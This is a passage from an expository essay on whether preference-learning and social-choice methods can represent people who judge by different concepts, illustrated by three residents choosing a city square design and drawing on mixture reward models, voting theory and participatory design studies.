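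## Can mixture models find groups that use different concepts?

One list of features may not suit everyone, but most people make too few choices for a system to learn a separate list for each person. A mixture model is a compromise that assumes the population contains several hidden groups whose members judge in similar ways. The system can then learn each group's way of judging from its members' combined choices.

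### The cost of pooling everyone

Suppose half of a city's residents judge squares only by shade and the other half only by lighting, and that the two features are independent and normally distributed. A single model that weights both features equally will agree with each resident on 75% of pairs. With four equal groups that each use a different feature, it will agree with each resident on 67%. For $k$ groups the figure is

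$$P(\text{agreement}) = 1-\frac{\arccos(1/\sqrt{k})}{\pi}$$

Here $1/\sqrt{k}$ is the correlation between the pooled score and any one group's feature. The formula is the same as in the calculation about Ben's sightlines, written with a different function. It gives 61% for nine groups and approaches 50% as the number of groups grows.

With two equal groups, changing the weights does not improve the average. A model that uses only shade agrees with the first half of the city on every pair and with the second half on 50% of pairs, which again averages 75%. If one group is larger, the most accurate single model matches the larger group's judgments and does no better than chance on the other group's.

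In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on the choices of two groups of raters, simulated by GPT-4, and varied the groups' sizes. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times larger, it predicted 42%. If the groups had used unrelated features, a model that ignored the smaller group would still have predicted about 50% of its choices. The groups therefore probably wanted opposite things, which is a difference in how they weighted the same features.

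In another of their experiments, which is closer to the city example, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. When GPT-2, a small early language model, was trained with a single reward model, it wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

### Fitting the groups

Nobody tells the system who belongs to which group, and it cannot work this out without knowing how each group judges. The usual method, called expectation-maximisation, starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability that person $i$ belongs to group $c$:

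$$\gamma_{ic}=\frac{\eta_c\prod_j P_c(\text{choice } j \text{ of person } i)}{\sum_{l}\eta_l\prod_j P_l(\text{choice } j \text{ of person } i)}$$

Here $\eta_c$ is the current estimate of group $c$'s share of the population, and $P_c$ is the probability that a member of the group would make that choice. The second step refits each group's model to everyone's choices, weighting person $i$'s choices by $\gamma_{ic}$, and sets each $\eta_c$ to the average of $\gamma_{ic}$ across people. The system repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

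Suppose one group gives shade a weight of 1 and ignores lighting, and an equally large group gives lighting a weight of 1 and ignores shade. Design A has two more units of shade than B and two fewer of lighting, so the first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second group 12%. Someone who picks A once therefore has an 88% chance of belonging to the first group, and someone who picks it twice has a 98% chance. In the next refit, that person's choices count 0.98 towards the first group's model and 0.02 towards the second group's.

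Chakraborty and colleagues use a simpler version that assigns each person entirely to the best-fitting group. With two groups of simulated raters, it sorted everyone correctly within four rounds. But the method can settle on a poor answer if it starts from a poor guess.

### Groups with their own features

If the groups differ only in their weights on one shared list, a mixture can't represent anything that the shared-feature formula could not. It merely adds the assumption that members of a group have the same weights. A more ambitious model gives each group its own features and lets members weight them differently:

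$$r_i(x)=\sum_k w_{ik}\, f_{g(i)k}(x)$$

where $g(i)$ is person $i$'s group. The features now have a subscript for the group, which puts this model halfway between the shared-feature and personal-feature formulas.

A single list could in principle hold every group's features, so the benefit of separate lists is that they make learning easier. If five groups have four features each, the system has to learn only four weights for a newcomer whose group is known, instead of 20. One group can also have a feature such as "dark or isolated" without adding terms to everyone else's model. And the system would learn a feature such as the memory of the market from the people who use it, without having to choose between it and shade for a short shared list. The drawback is that the system learns each group's features from fewer choices, and a small group may not supply enough.

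The idea is older than INDSCAL. In 1963, the psychologists Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick objected to describing a theoretical average person who, in Marti and colleagues' account, might not resemble any actual participant. Tucker and Messick analysed how people judged the distances between things and found several distinct, consistent viewpoints. Their method can draw a separate map for each viewpoint, whereas INDSCAL uses one map for everyone and stretches it differently for each person.

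### How many groups, or how many features?

Expectation-maximisation requires the number of groups to be set in advance. The Chinese restaurant process avoids this by treating groups as tables in a restaurant with unlimited tables. After $n$ people have sat down, the next person joins a table of $n_c$ people with probability $n_c/(n+\theta)$ and starts a new table with probability $\theta/(n+\theta)$. With $\theta=1$ and tables of seven and three, the eleventh person joins the larger table with probability 7/11, joins the smaller one with probability 3/11 and starts a new one with probability 1/11.

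The model combines these starting probabilities with how well each person's answers match those of the people at each table. Marti and colleagues used this process, with $\theta=1$, to count variants of concepts such as "finch". For 100 people, the process produces about five groups on average before any answers are used, so the 9 to 19 they found for politicians came from the answers. They found similar numbers when they removed the preference for fewer groups.

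A mixture model assigns each person to only one group. If Ana's group cares about shade and Chen's cares about the memory of the market, a resident who cares about both needs a third group. Ten features allow 1,024 different combinations, and each would need its own group.

In the Indian buffet process, which Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2005, each person can take any subset of an endless row of dishes. The $n$th person takes each previously taken dish with probability $m_k/n$, where $m_k$ is the number of earlier people who took it, and then tries $\alpha/n$ new dishes on average. If six of ten residents use shade and only Chen uses the market, the eleventh has a 6 in 11 chance of using shade and a 1 in 11 of using the market. Each list has $\alpha$ features on average and can always include one that nobody has used before.

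This fits the problem of differing concepts much better, because people can share some features without sharing all of them. Yet researchers who model preferences rarely use it, probably because it is hard to fit. With 100 people and 20 features, the system must infer 2,000 yes-or-no entries while also learning what the features are. Changing one entry can change the best value of many others, and neural networks are usually trained through small adjustments, which do not suit entries that are either on or off. Choices also provide little evidence about each entry, because a zero weight is hard to tell from a small one.

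### Can choices reveal the groups at all?

Suppose each resident anonymously answers one question about two squares that differ only in shade. Half the residents have a weight of 1 on shade and half a weight of −1. Each square will get 50% of the votes, however much shade it has, and the same would happen if everyone flipped a coin. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this kind of case to prove that one comparison per person does not identify the distribution of people's weights, even with infinitely many people.

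*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that anonymous comparisons do not determine the average of people's scores either. If 73% of choices favor A over B, everyone may score A 1 point higher. Or half the people may be indifferent while the other half score A 3.2 points higher, for an average gap of 1.6.

Asking the same person twice helps. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that

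$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two people disagree on a question and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person's two answers differ. The persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is 0 if everyone has the same probability of each answer and 1 if the population splits into two equal camps that never waver. If two residents disagree 40% of the time and a resident contradicts herself 10% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.6.

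Repeating a question cannot distinguish people who waver between two answers from people who have no preference and were made to choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that this requires letting people abstain. The formula also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first given the person's views, so disagreement will look more persistent than it is if people remember their first answer. A high $\tau$ on one question shows that people differ, but not whether they differ in weights or in features.

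Another solution is to offer three options at once. Suppose three squares have 1, 2 and 3 units of shade and are otherwise alike. Someone with a weight of 1 on shade chooses them with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, and someone with a weight of −1 does the reverse. A city split equally between these two types of people will choose the middle square 24% of the time, whereas a city where everyone chooses at random will choose it 33% of the time. Choices between any two of the squares would split 50–50 in both cities, but the middle square's lower share in the three-way choice reveals the two groups.

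Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that choices among three options identify the whole distribution of weights if the options vary enough. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different model of choice. In practice, adding a third option can help only a little. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with three personalities, two of them opposites, and used one answer per person. With two options, predictions for the opposite personalities were right 52% and 55% of the time. With three, they were right 58% of the time for both. Models trained on plenty of data with the true labels were right 76% and 77% of the time.

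These results say less about concepts than they seem to, because the theorem assumes that the analyst already knows the features and that everyone shares them. Without known features to connect one option to another, three options may not be enough. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example in which two equal groups rank four options:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
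| One possibility | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Another possibility | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

If each person ranks only two or three of the options, both possibilities produce the same rankings in the same proportions. Rankings of all four would distinguish them. More generally, Li and colleagues adapt a proof that rankings of $2k-1$ or fewer options cannot always identify $k$ groups. In their simulations, using pairwise comparisons to sort people into three or four groups was no more accurate than guessing.

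Their remedy is to have a language model write more answers and place them below the ones people ranked. Nobody has judged the new answers, so any extra information comes from the assumption that people would have liked them less. It is safer to record which choices came from the same person. With enough varied comparisons, we can identify an individual's weights on known features even from choices between two options, but Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features. An embedding with a thousand dimensions would require at least a thousand comparisons per person.

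### Do the groups in language models share one embedding?

Three proposals from 2024 brought hidden groups or hidden personal variables to language models, and a fourth, from 2026, tries to make the components readable. They differ in how much they leave to the person or the group:

| Method | What can differ | What everyone shares |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | An ideal point for each person | The space that contains the points |
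| Variational preference learning | A hidden vector for each person | The network that reads the vector |
| MaxMin-RLHF | A reward model for each group | The language model that training starts from |
| Sparse reward experts | How much each expert counts | The embedding and the experts |

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, place options in a learned space and assume that people prefer whatever is closest to their own ideal point, which is a blend of a few prototypes. If $f(x)$ is the position of an option and $a_i$ is person $i$'s ideal point, then

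$$-\lVert f(x)-a_i\rVert^2 = 2a_i^{\top}f(x)-\lVert f(x)\rVert^2-\lVert a_i\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every option, so it does not affect choices. The second is the same for every person, so people's choices can differ only through their personal weights, $2a_i$, on the shared features $f(x)$. PAL's prototypes can therefore represent groups with different weights, but not groups with different embeddings.

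PAL's developers added colour filters to pictures to create two artificial groups with different tastes. PAL predicted 95.2% of these groups' choices, while a single model predicted 75.4%. On real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, PAL's accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. The developers attribute the similar results to the data, because the people who compared the summaries had to follow strict criteria. In a collection of real choices between pictures, different people disagreed on only 701 of 12,487 pairs.

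Variational preference learning represents each person with a hidden vector instead of assigning them to a fixed group. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), one network computes this vector from several of the person's choices, and another uses it to score new options. The second network could in principle compute different features for different people. Poddar and colleagues report improvements of 10% to 25% over earlier methods on language tasks where they had built in conflicting preferences.

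However, the second network can learn to ignore the vector. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the method separated two kinds of user in a simple data set about pets, but merged all the users in harder data sets with two or four kinds. In one failed case, reversing all of a person's choices left their vector almost unchanged. Kim and Kim reduced the problem by inventing an opposite for each user during training, someone who dislikes what the user likes, and pushing the two vectors apart. But Chen, the resident, is not Ana's opposite, so this training may help less when people use different features.

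Results for real users are also weak. Ryan and colleagues found that PAL and variational preference learning correctly predicted 54% to 61% of choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, while ordinary reward models of the same sizes correctly predicted 62% to 69%. The ordinary models had an advantage because they trained on all the available data, including choices the researchers had filtered out for the other methods.

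*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses several small scoring functions, called sparse experts, on top of one fixed embedding, with a router that sets how much each one counts for a given question. Training normally produces experts that behave almost identically, so the paper adds penalties that make the router rely on few experts at a time, use all of them overall, and keep their judgments distinct. Of the 50 questions the router assigned most strongly to each expert, an average of 84.8% belonged to that expert's main category, compared with 60.8% without the penalties. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

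The specialised experts were also easier to recombine for an individual. Adjusting the router with 50 examples of someone's preferences improved accuracy on one benchmark by 25.8 points for the specialised experts and 9.6 points for the ordinary ones. But the experts had specialised in topics (academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions), so they are not evidence of groups of people who use different concepts. Each expert is a set of weights on the same embedding, so they too differ only in weights.

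MaxMin-RLHF gives each group the most freedom to learn its own features, since it trains a whole reward model for each. Chidambaram and colleagues similarly train a separate language model for each group. They tested this on simulated people from four countries, whose answers followed real opinion polls. Accuracy was 2.9 points higher than with a single shared model for Britain, the smallest group, and 1.3 points higher for Pakistan, but 1.7 points lower for Indonesia and 0.7 points lower for Mexico. No one checked whether the separate models had learned different features or only different weights.

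### Missing groups and imaginary ones

A mixture model can overlook a small group even when its members are consistent. When the model is allowed one more group, it adds the one that most improves the overall fit. Fitting 500 people slightly better can improve the overall fit more than fitting ten people much better, so the model may split Ana's group into people who like shade somewhat and people who like it a lot before it finds anyone like Chen.

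The Chinese restaurant process has a milder form of this problem. With Marti and colleagues' settings, suppose that 60 of 99 people give identical answers to all 36 questions. A newcomer who differs from them on four questions would almost certainly join their group, unless another group fitted better, while one who differs on five would probably start a new group. But two newcomers who share the same four differences would probably be grouped together, separately from the 60. Chen's concern is therefore much easier to find if at least one other resident in the data shares it and several questions could reveal it in both residents' answers.

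The opposite mistake is to find groups where there are none. If people's weights on shade are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a model fitted with two groups will produce one that likes shade and one that dislikes it, although most residents near the boundary have more in common with each other than with the extremes of their own groups. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum and defend discrete types as a useful approximation. That seems fair for predicting choices, but it would be a mistake to invite someone to a planning meeting to represent the residents who dislike shade, because they are not a distinct group.

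Even a well-separated cluster may not be a community. People who always choose well-lit squares may include some who care about lighting and others who, like Ben, care about sightlines. The former market traders share a history and form a community, but they may disagree about the squares and end up in several clusters. A planner could divide the questions in half and fit the groups to each half separately. If the same people ended up together both times, the groups would not just be a result of which questions she happened to ask. She would still have to ask the members why they chose as they did before concluding that they share a concept.

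## How can people who do not share concepts decide together?

After sorting residents into groups, a planner still has to choose which square to build. The city has one site, and Ana, Ben and Chen will all have to live with what goes there. They could vote by ranking the options. Voters don't have to give their reasons, so they need the same options but not the same features.

Suppose Ana ranks the designs A, B, C. Ben ranks them B, C, A, because the trees in A would block his view. Chen ranks them C, A, B, because B would pave over the entire market site. Under the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none, so each design gets three points. Comparing the designs in pairs does not break the tie, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority's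 preferences form a loop even though every voter's ranking is consistent.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe one way out, the maximal lottery. It picks the winner at random, with chances set so that no other option or lottery would win more votes against it on average. Here each design would have a one in three chance. No voting rule avoids such problems completely. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow studied in 1951. A voting rule should work for any set of rankings, produce a consistent collective ranking and respect unanimous preferences. Its ranking of A against B should depend only on how people rank A against B. Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all these conditions.

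People can also change the options. For example, the city could revise design A so that its benches stand where the stalls were and have the traders' names carved into them. If Chen then ranks A first, C second and B third, A wins with four points, against three for B and two for C. This does not require Chen to take more interest in shade or Ana to care about the traders.

The result is less secure if a model's prediction replaces Chen's ballot. Suppose the city uses a model to predict ballots so that it doesn't have to call a vote after every revision. The model has features for shade, seating, lighting and sightlines, and it predicts Ana's and Ben's ballots correctly. It detects no pattern in Chen's earlier choices, so it defaults to the average resident's ranking of the designs, which is B, A, C.

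| Design | Points with Chen's own ballot | Points with the predicted ballot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 1 |

Design B now wins, although it is Chen's last choice. People can vote without sharing features, but a model can predict their votes only if it has each voter's features.

### Models that vote for people

A food charity in Pittsburgh, 412 Food Rescue, has tried this kind of voting. It matches donated food with organisations that can use it, and staff had to make over 100 matches on a busy day. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019, *WeBuildAI*) worked for a year with staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to design an algorithm that would recommend matches. Each participant built a model of their own judgment. For every donation, the models rank the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings.

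In *WeBuildAI*, participants trained their models by choosing between pairs of imaginary recipients, and most also wrote a scoring rule by hand. On 50 new pairs, the trained models agreed with their owners 83% of the time on average, and the hand-written rules 78%. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), reported roughly 90% accuracy for the trained models. Accuracy varied widely between participants. For one volunteer, the trained model was right 56% of the time and the hand-written rule 80%. Of the 15 people who compared their two models, ten chose the trained one. One man kept his own rule, although it was right 76% of the time and the trained model 90%, because he thought a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case choices.

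The participants wanted unequal votes, and on average gave the charity's staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without making journeys longer.

Everyone's model used the same eight factors, such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. The researchers chose factors that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and that had reliable data. Some people had also cared about how fast an organisation could hand out food, but this is not among the eight. The people who eat the food did not take part, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The project therefore shows that people with different priorities can delegate a decision to models and find the result fair,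 but it hardly tests what happens when their concepts differ.

The simulated juries in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* have the same limitation. The system adapts to changing values by adding new jurors, but it fits their weights to the old features, so a new concern could not affect the vote. In the paper, simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Four voting rules picked the same answer in seven cases out of nine when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one case out of three when the jury was mixed. The choice of rule may therefore matter most when people differ most, although three questions and simulated jurors are weak evidence.

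### The vote inside a reward model

Developers who train one reward model on many people's choices are also holding a vote, though few would describe it that way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied training data with hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but that the model cannot see. It could be who made the choice or which criteria they used. They proved that the trained model ranks options by Borda count, which they define as an option's average chance of winning a comparison:

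$$\text{Borda}(x)=\text{average over } y \text{ of } P(x \text{ chosen over } y)$$

When the Bradley-Terry scores fit the data as well as possible, each option's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average win rate. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so ranking options by score must give the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

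The revised designs show how this works. On the residents' own ballots, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer A to C, and two prefer B to C. Design A therefore wins 67% of its comparisons on average, B 50% and C 33%, a ratio of four points to three to two. The best-fitting scores are about 0.47, 0 and −0.47. They predict that A beats B 61% of the time and C 72%. The actual figure is 67% in both cases, which is the average of the two predictions.

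The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a model that can give each option any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Developers also often replace people's votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins.

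Borda counting tends to favour options that many people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, it can reject an option that would beat every other option head-to-head. If three people rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then A beats each rival by three votes to two, but B wins the Borda count by seven points to six. That may be a reasonable compromise. The count is harder to defend when a minority has much more at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, students judge a chatbot that advises on college admissions, and most come from families too rich to qualify for a Pell Grant, which is aid for poorer students. Suppose that four in five students find advice about the grant a nuisance and each lose one point, while the fifth gains ten. The advice does good on average but loses 80% of its comparisons,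 so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect such cases. Their model gives each option a range of scores, and a wide range suggests that people are judging it differently. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the model, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness judgments alone, 77% for harmlessness judgments alone, and only 53% for the two combined. A planner could use this method to find designs that divide residents, but not to learn that the dispute over design C concerns a market.

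### When everyone agrees and the model does not

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of shared features can reverse a unanimous preference, even when each person's own ranking fits those features perfectly. Ana, Ben and Chen could all prefer one design to another, each for a different reason, and the trained model could still score the other design higher. A model with unrestricted scores would respect their agreement, but most models calculate scores from a shared set of features.

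Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the problem with a case that has only one voter. For example, suppose a resident gives shade a weight of 0.5 and lighting a weight of 1. Design P has one more unit of shade than Q and the same lighting. Design R has 0.1 less shade than Q and 0.1 more lighting. If Q scores 0, the resident scores P at 0.5 and R at 0.05, and so prefers R to Q. Suppose also that the squares of the learned weights must add up to 1. Training on the resident's three choices then gives shade a weight of almost 1 and lighting a weight of about 0.06, so R scores −0.09, below Q. The model gets this small comparison wrong because training puts nearly all of the limited weight on shade to fit the two comparisons with P, where the features differ most.

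Ordinary training has no such limit, but disagreement between people has a similar effect. If some people prefer P to Q and others prefer Q to P, a large gap between the two scores in either direction is badly wrong for someone, so the model cannot fit every comparison by raising its weights. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and with some small neural networks. They could rule it out for weighted sums only under idealised conditions, in which the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the two options are the same distance apart in every pair.

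Ge and colleagues offer a voting rule that always respects unanimity, but it assumes that the shared features can express every voter's ranking. People with different concepts may not meet this condition. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop it and let each option's score include a correction:

$$r(x)=\sum_k w_k f_k(x)+\varepsilon_x$$

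Their method finds the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect unanimous preferences, and majority preferences wherever these do not form a cycle. If three squares have 0, 1 and 2 units of shade and everyone likes the middle one best, no weight on shade can put it first, but a correction to its score can. The size of the corrections measures how badly the shared features express what people want. Each correction applies only to one known option, so it cannot help score a new design. The researchers also tested a version that uses only the weights, which they chose with the corrections in mind. On a dataset of people's real choices, it produced 16% fewer violations than ordinary training.

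These theorems prove that reversals can happen, not that they are common. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. But in a small group without shared concepts, agreement about a particular option may be the only common ground, so a method that can reverse that agreement is a poor choice.

### Voting on reasons

A city might want to give reasons for its decision, and so have residents vote on the reasons first. This can go wrong even when everyone accepts the same reasons. Suppose all three residents agree that the city should build a design only if it is both comfortable and safe, and they judge one design as follows:

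| | Comfortable? | Safe? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most voters think the design is comfortable, and most think it is safe, but most vote against building it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later named the general problem the discursive dilemma. The city has to choose between following the majority's reasons and following its conclusion.

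The city does not have this choice when residents lack shared reasons. Suppose another design has plenty of shade, poor sightlines and no trace of the market. All three residents may accept these facts, yet Ana votes for the design because of the shade, and Ben and Chen vote against it for different reasons. A vote on the facts would be unanimous but would not decide whether to adopt the design.

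The residents could instead vote on which considerations should count. Ana would vote for shade, Ben for sightlines and Chen for the memory of the market. Each consideration would lose two to one, leaving the city with no criteria. People therefore need to recognise one another's reasons before a vote on reasons makes sense, but they can vote on the designs without doing so.

### Merging the lists

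People can also build a common set of concepts before deciding. Decision analysts do this with value trees, which divide broad aims into narrower ones. Ralph Keeney, Ortwin Renn and Detlof von Winterfeldt used the method in a 1987 study of West German energy policy. They interviewed organisations with very different views, drew a tree for each and combined the trees into one. A combined tree for the square might have comfort, safety and memory as its main branches. Shade and seating would go under comfort, and lighting and sightlines under safety.

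This is the pooled list again, but people have supplied the entries and can check them. The way the tree is divided also affects how much weight each aim gets. If the city weights the main branches equally, memory gets a third of the total. If it weights the five narrowest aims equally, memory gets a fifth, because nobody has divided it into parts. Chen could raise its share back to a third by listing the gate and the traders' names separately, since memory would then have two of the six aims.

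Daniele Porello and Ulle Endriss treat merging ontologies as a voting problem. Each person submits a set of statements about what exists and how things are related, and a rule determines which statements go into the common set. They distinguish leaving a statement out from denying it. This distinction helps Chen, because Ana and Ben have never denied that the site is a memorial. A rule that requires majority support would drop the statement, while a rule that accepts anything nobody denies would keep it.

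The second rule can produce contradictions. Suppose Ana says the site is a public square, Ben says public squares are open to any use, and Chen says the site is a memorial and that memorials are not open to any use. Each of them is consistent, and none has denied what another said, but together their statements imply that the site both is and is not open to any use. Someone has to decide which statement to give up, and that brings back the original disagreement.

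The moral graph, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed in 2024, relies on people's judgments about one another's values instead of a simple count. A chatbot interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a certain kind of choice, and summarises each answer on a card. Other participants then judge whether someone who has moved from one card's way of choosing to another's has become wiser. These judgments link the cards in a graph, and the process favours cards that many people think are wiser than the alternatives.

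A concept that only Chen started with could do well in this process. Ana might decide that someone who used to notice only benches and now also notices what stood there before has learned something. But she has to understand Chen's card to judge this, and the chatbot's wording may not match what Chen meant. "Wiser" is also a thick concept. If Ana and Ben apply it differently, the graph will combine answers to different questions.

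### Letting people write the proposals

Other methods let participants state their concerns in their own words, then look for statements that many people can support. On Polis, an online platform that Taiwan has used for public consultations, anyone can submit a short statement, and others agree, disagree or pass. Chen could write "Keep the market gate" without waiting for a researcher to list the memory of the market as a feature. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support across the groups. But a pass is as ambiguous as a neutral mark in the Montreal study of public spaces.

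Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write new statements based on what participants have said. The aim is a short list that represents everyone fairly. If five statements are to represent 100 people, any 20 who would all strongly support the same statement are entitled to one they like about as much. This protects a fairly large minority with an unusual concern, but it would not guarantee a statement for a group of ten former market traders. The method also relies on a model to predict who would support each statement, and its prediction for Chen could be as wrong as the ballot in the earlier example.

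Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024) has a similar weakness but includes a way to correct it. It drafts several statements from a small group's written opinions, predicts how each member would rank them, and combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. If the first draft left out the market, Chen could say so at this stage, which would be impossible if the city acted on the predicted rankings alone.

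People may also support the same statement because they read it differently. Ana and Ben would both vote for "The square should be welcoming", but the city would learn nothing about whether to plant trees. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, make the same point about chatbots: a user and a system may both say "fairness" but apply it by different criteria. They argue that a system should bring such disagreements into the open as well as combine preferences. The planner could ask supporters of the statement about the square to pick out welcoming squares from photographs.

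### Who describes the options?

All of these methods require someone to describe the options or statements, so one might object that they still depend on shared concepts. If the city's leaflet lists only the shade and lighting of each design, Chen cannot tell which one keeps the gate, and a secret ballot will not help.

The objection holds for summaries but is weaker against fuller descriptions. A drawing or a visit to the site lets people apply concepts that the planner has never heard of. Chen can see the gate in a drawing of design C even if the architect included it for decoration. People who compare two chatbot answers also read the whole text and can judge it by any standard they like. But someone still chooses which designs to draw. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* has a language model write answers that vary along moral dimensions the researchers set in advance, so a juror with a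 different concern might find that the answers don't differ on it.

Deciding what counts as a separate option also requires concepts, and that decision can change the result. Suppose the city adds two versions of design B that differ from it only in lamp colour, and all three residents rank them just below B. With five options, a first place earns four points and a last place none. Design B now beats A by nine points to eight, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Halpern and colleagues explain that reward models have the same weakness, since language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer.

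One remedy Halpern and colleagues describe gives each option a weight equal to the share of all possible options that are closer to it than to any other on the list. The three versions of B would then split roughly the weight that B had alone. They note that the result depends on how one measures closeness. If the measure uses only shade and lighting, design C and a bare square with no gate count as duplicates because they have the same amount of both, even though Chen considers them nearly opposite. A city that uses this method should therefore ask residents which designs they consider the same and let them propose their own.

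### Agreeing without shared reasons

The revised design A won because Ana liked the shade and Chen liked what the benches commemorated. In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such outcomes "incompletely theorized agreements." For example, people can agree that the law should protect endangered species while holding different theories about why. Sunstein thought that this helps people with deep disagreements live together, because they can settle a case without rejecting anyone's basic principles.

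Such an agreement may not last beyond the case it settled. Suppose that after ten years the carved benches have worn out and the city can buy more comfortable ones without names. Ana will think buying them keeps to the agreement, and Chen will think it breaks the agreement. The vote cannot show who is right, because it recorded only the choice of design, not the reasons for it. The residents could reduce this risk by writing down what each expects the design to do, even if they do not accept one another's reasons. The city would then at least know whom to consult before replacing anything.

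Research on language gives some support to the idea that people can coordinate without sharing concepts. In *Avoiding Conflict*, Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) question the common assumption that people understand each other because a shared upbringing has given them similar concepts. They represented two speakers with computer models that learn word meanings from different texts, then chose which dimensions of meaning each model would use. They could often make the two sets of meanings more alike overall by choosing dimensions that did not correlate with each other. They conclude that communication is better understood as avoiding conflict than as maximizing agreement.

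This is weak evidence about residents, since the speakers were statistical models and had nothing to decide. Kabbach and Herbelot also cite a less encouraging case. When designers of early computer systems asked people to name functions, agreement ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, where 1 would be complete agreement. This caused trouble because users had to type the word the system expected. Ana and Chen did not need a common word to choose a bench, but they will need one if they have to write the rules for maintaining it.

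## Should everyone's judgments be fitted to one set of concepts?

The rules for maintaining the benches have to mean the same thing to the inspector, the contractor and anyone who complains. The city could likewise have all its systems judge squares by one set of concepts. Or it could give each resident an assistant that uses their own concepts, so that Chen's would look for traces of the market and Ben's would check the view across the paving. Chen would gain something from either policy.

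### What common categories make possible

In the United States, a new wheelchair ramp may generally rise by no more than one inch for every twelve inches of length. A wheelchair user who finds a steeper one can measure it and complain, even if the builder sincerely considers it accessible. If each builder's own concept of accessibility applied instead, wheelchair users would be protected only when the builder happened to agree with them.

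Comparison also requires common concepts. If the city wants to know whether squares are less safe in its poorer districts, it has to apply one definition of safety to every district. If it used each district's own concept, a district could score well because its residents had stopped expecting working lamps.

Computer scientists have a practical version of this argument. Two databases are of little use together if one uses "safety" to label records of lighting and the other uses it to label records of traffic accidents. In the early 1990s, Tom Gruber proposed that AI systems share knowledge through a common vocabulary, which he called an ontology. He assumed that for such systems "what exists is that which can be represented", as Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) recount in *Ontologies in Design*.

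A common list can even draw attention to neglected things. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe nurses in Iowa who drew up a standard list of nursing tasks, partly because hospital records left out much of what nurses did. The nurses also worried that a detailed list would help managers control them. A common list with an entry for the memory of a site would help Chen more than a private list would, because the city would have to fill in that entry for every design.

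### What a common set can leave out

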